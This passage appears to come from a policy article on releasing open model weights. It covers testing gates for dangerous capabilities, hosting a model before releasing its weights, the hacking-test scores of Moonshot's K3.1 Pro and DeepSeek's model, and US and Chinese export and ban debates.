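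That gate should be stricter for publishing weights than for offering the same model as a hosted service. Testers would have to examine the model with its safeguards removed and after fine-tuning for the dangerous task, since somebody will probably do both. They should also consider what people can already download, because blocking a model that adds nothing to the existing danger achieves little. Moonshot applied a version of this standard to K3.1 Pro, which scored 81% on the hacking test. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so K3.1 Pro did not set a new record for open models. The weakness of this standard is that one careless developer can raise the level of existing danger against which everyone else's models are judged.

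A developer could also host a model first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. In the example, this is worth 12 if hosting brings the same income and reveals the same dangers as publishing the weights. In practice, hosting would reveal fewer dangers, because users of a hosted model can't remove its safeguards as freely. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing its weights, but it had announced the publication deadline in advance, so it is unclear whether any finding would have changed its plans.

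Mozilla reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A US ban would not have applied to Moonshot or Z.ai when they published from China. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws, according to AsiaOne. If the final rules treat general-purpose models with those abilities as restricted tools, Chinese developers might need permission before publishing the models' weights.
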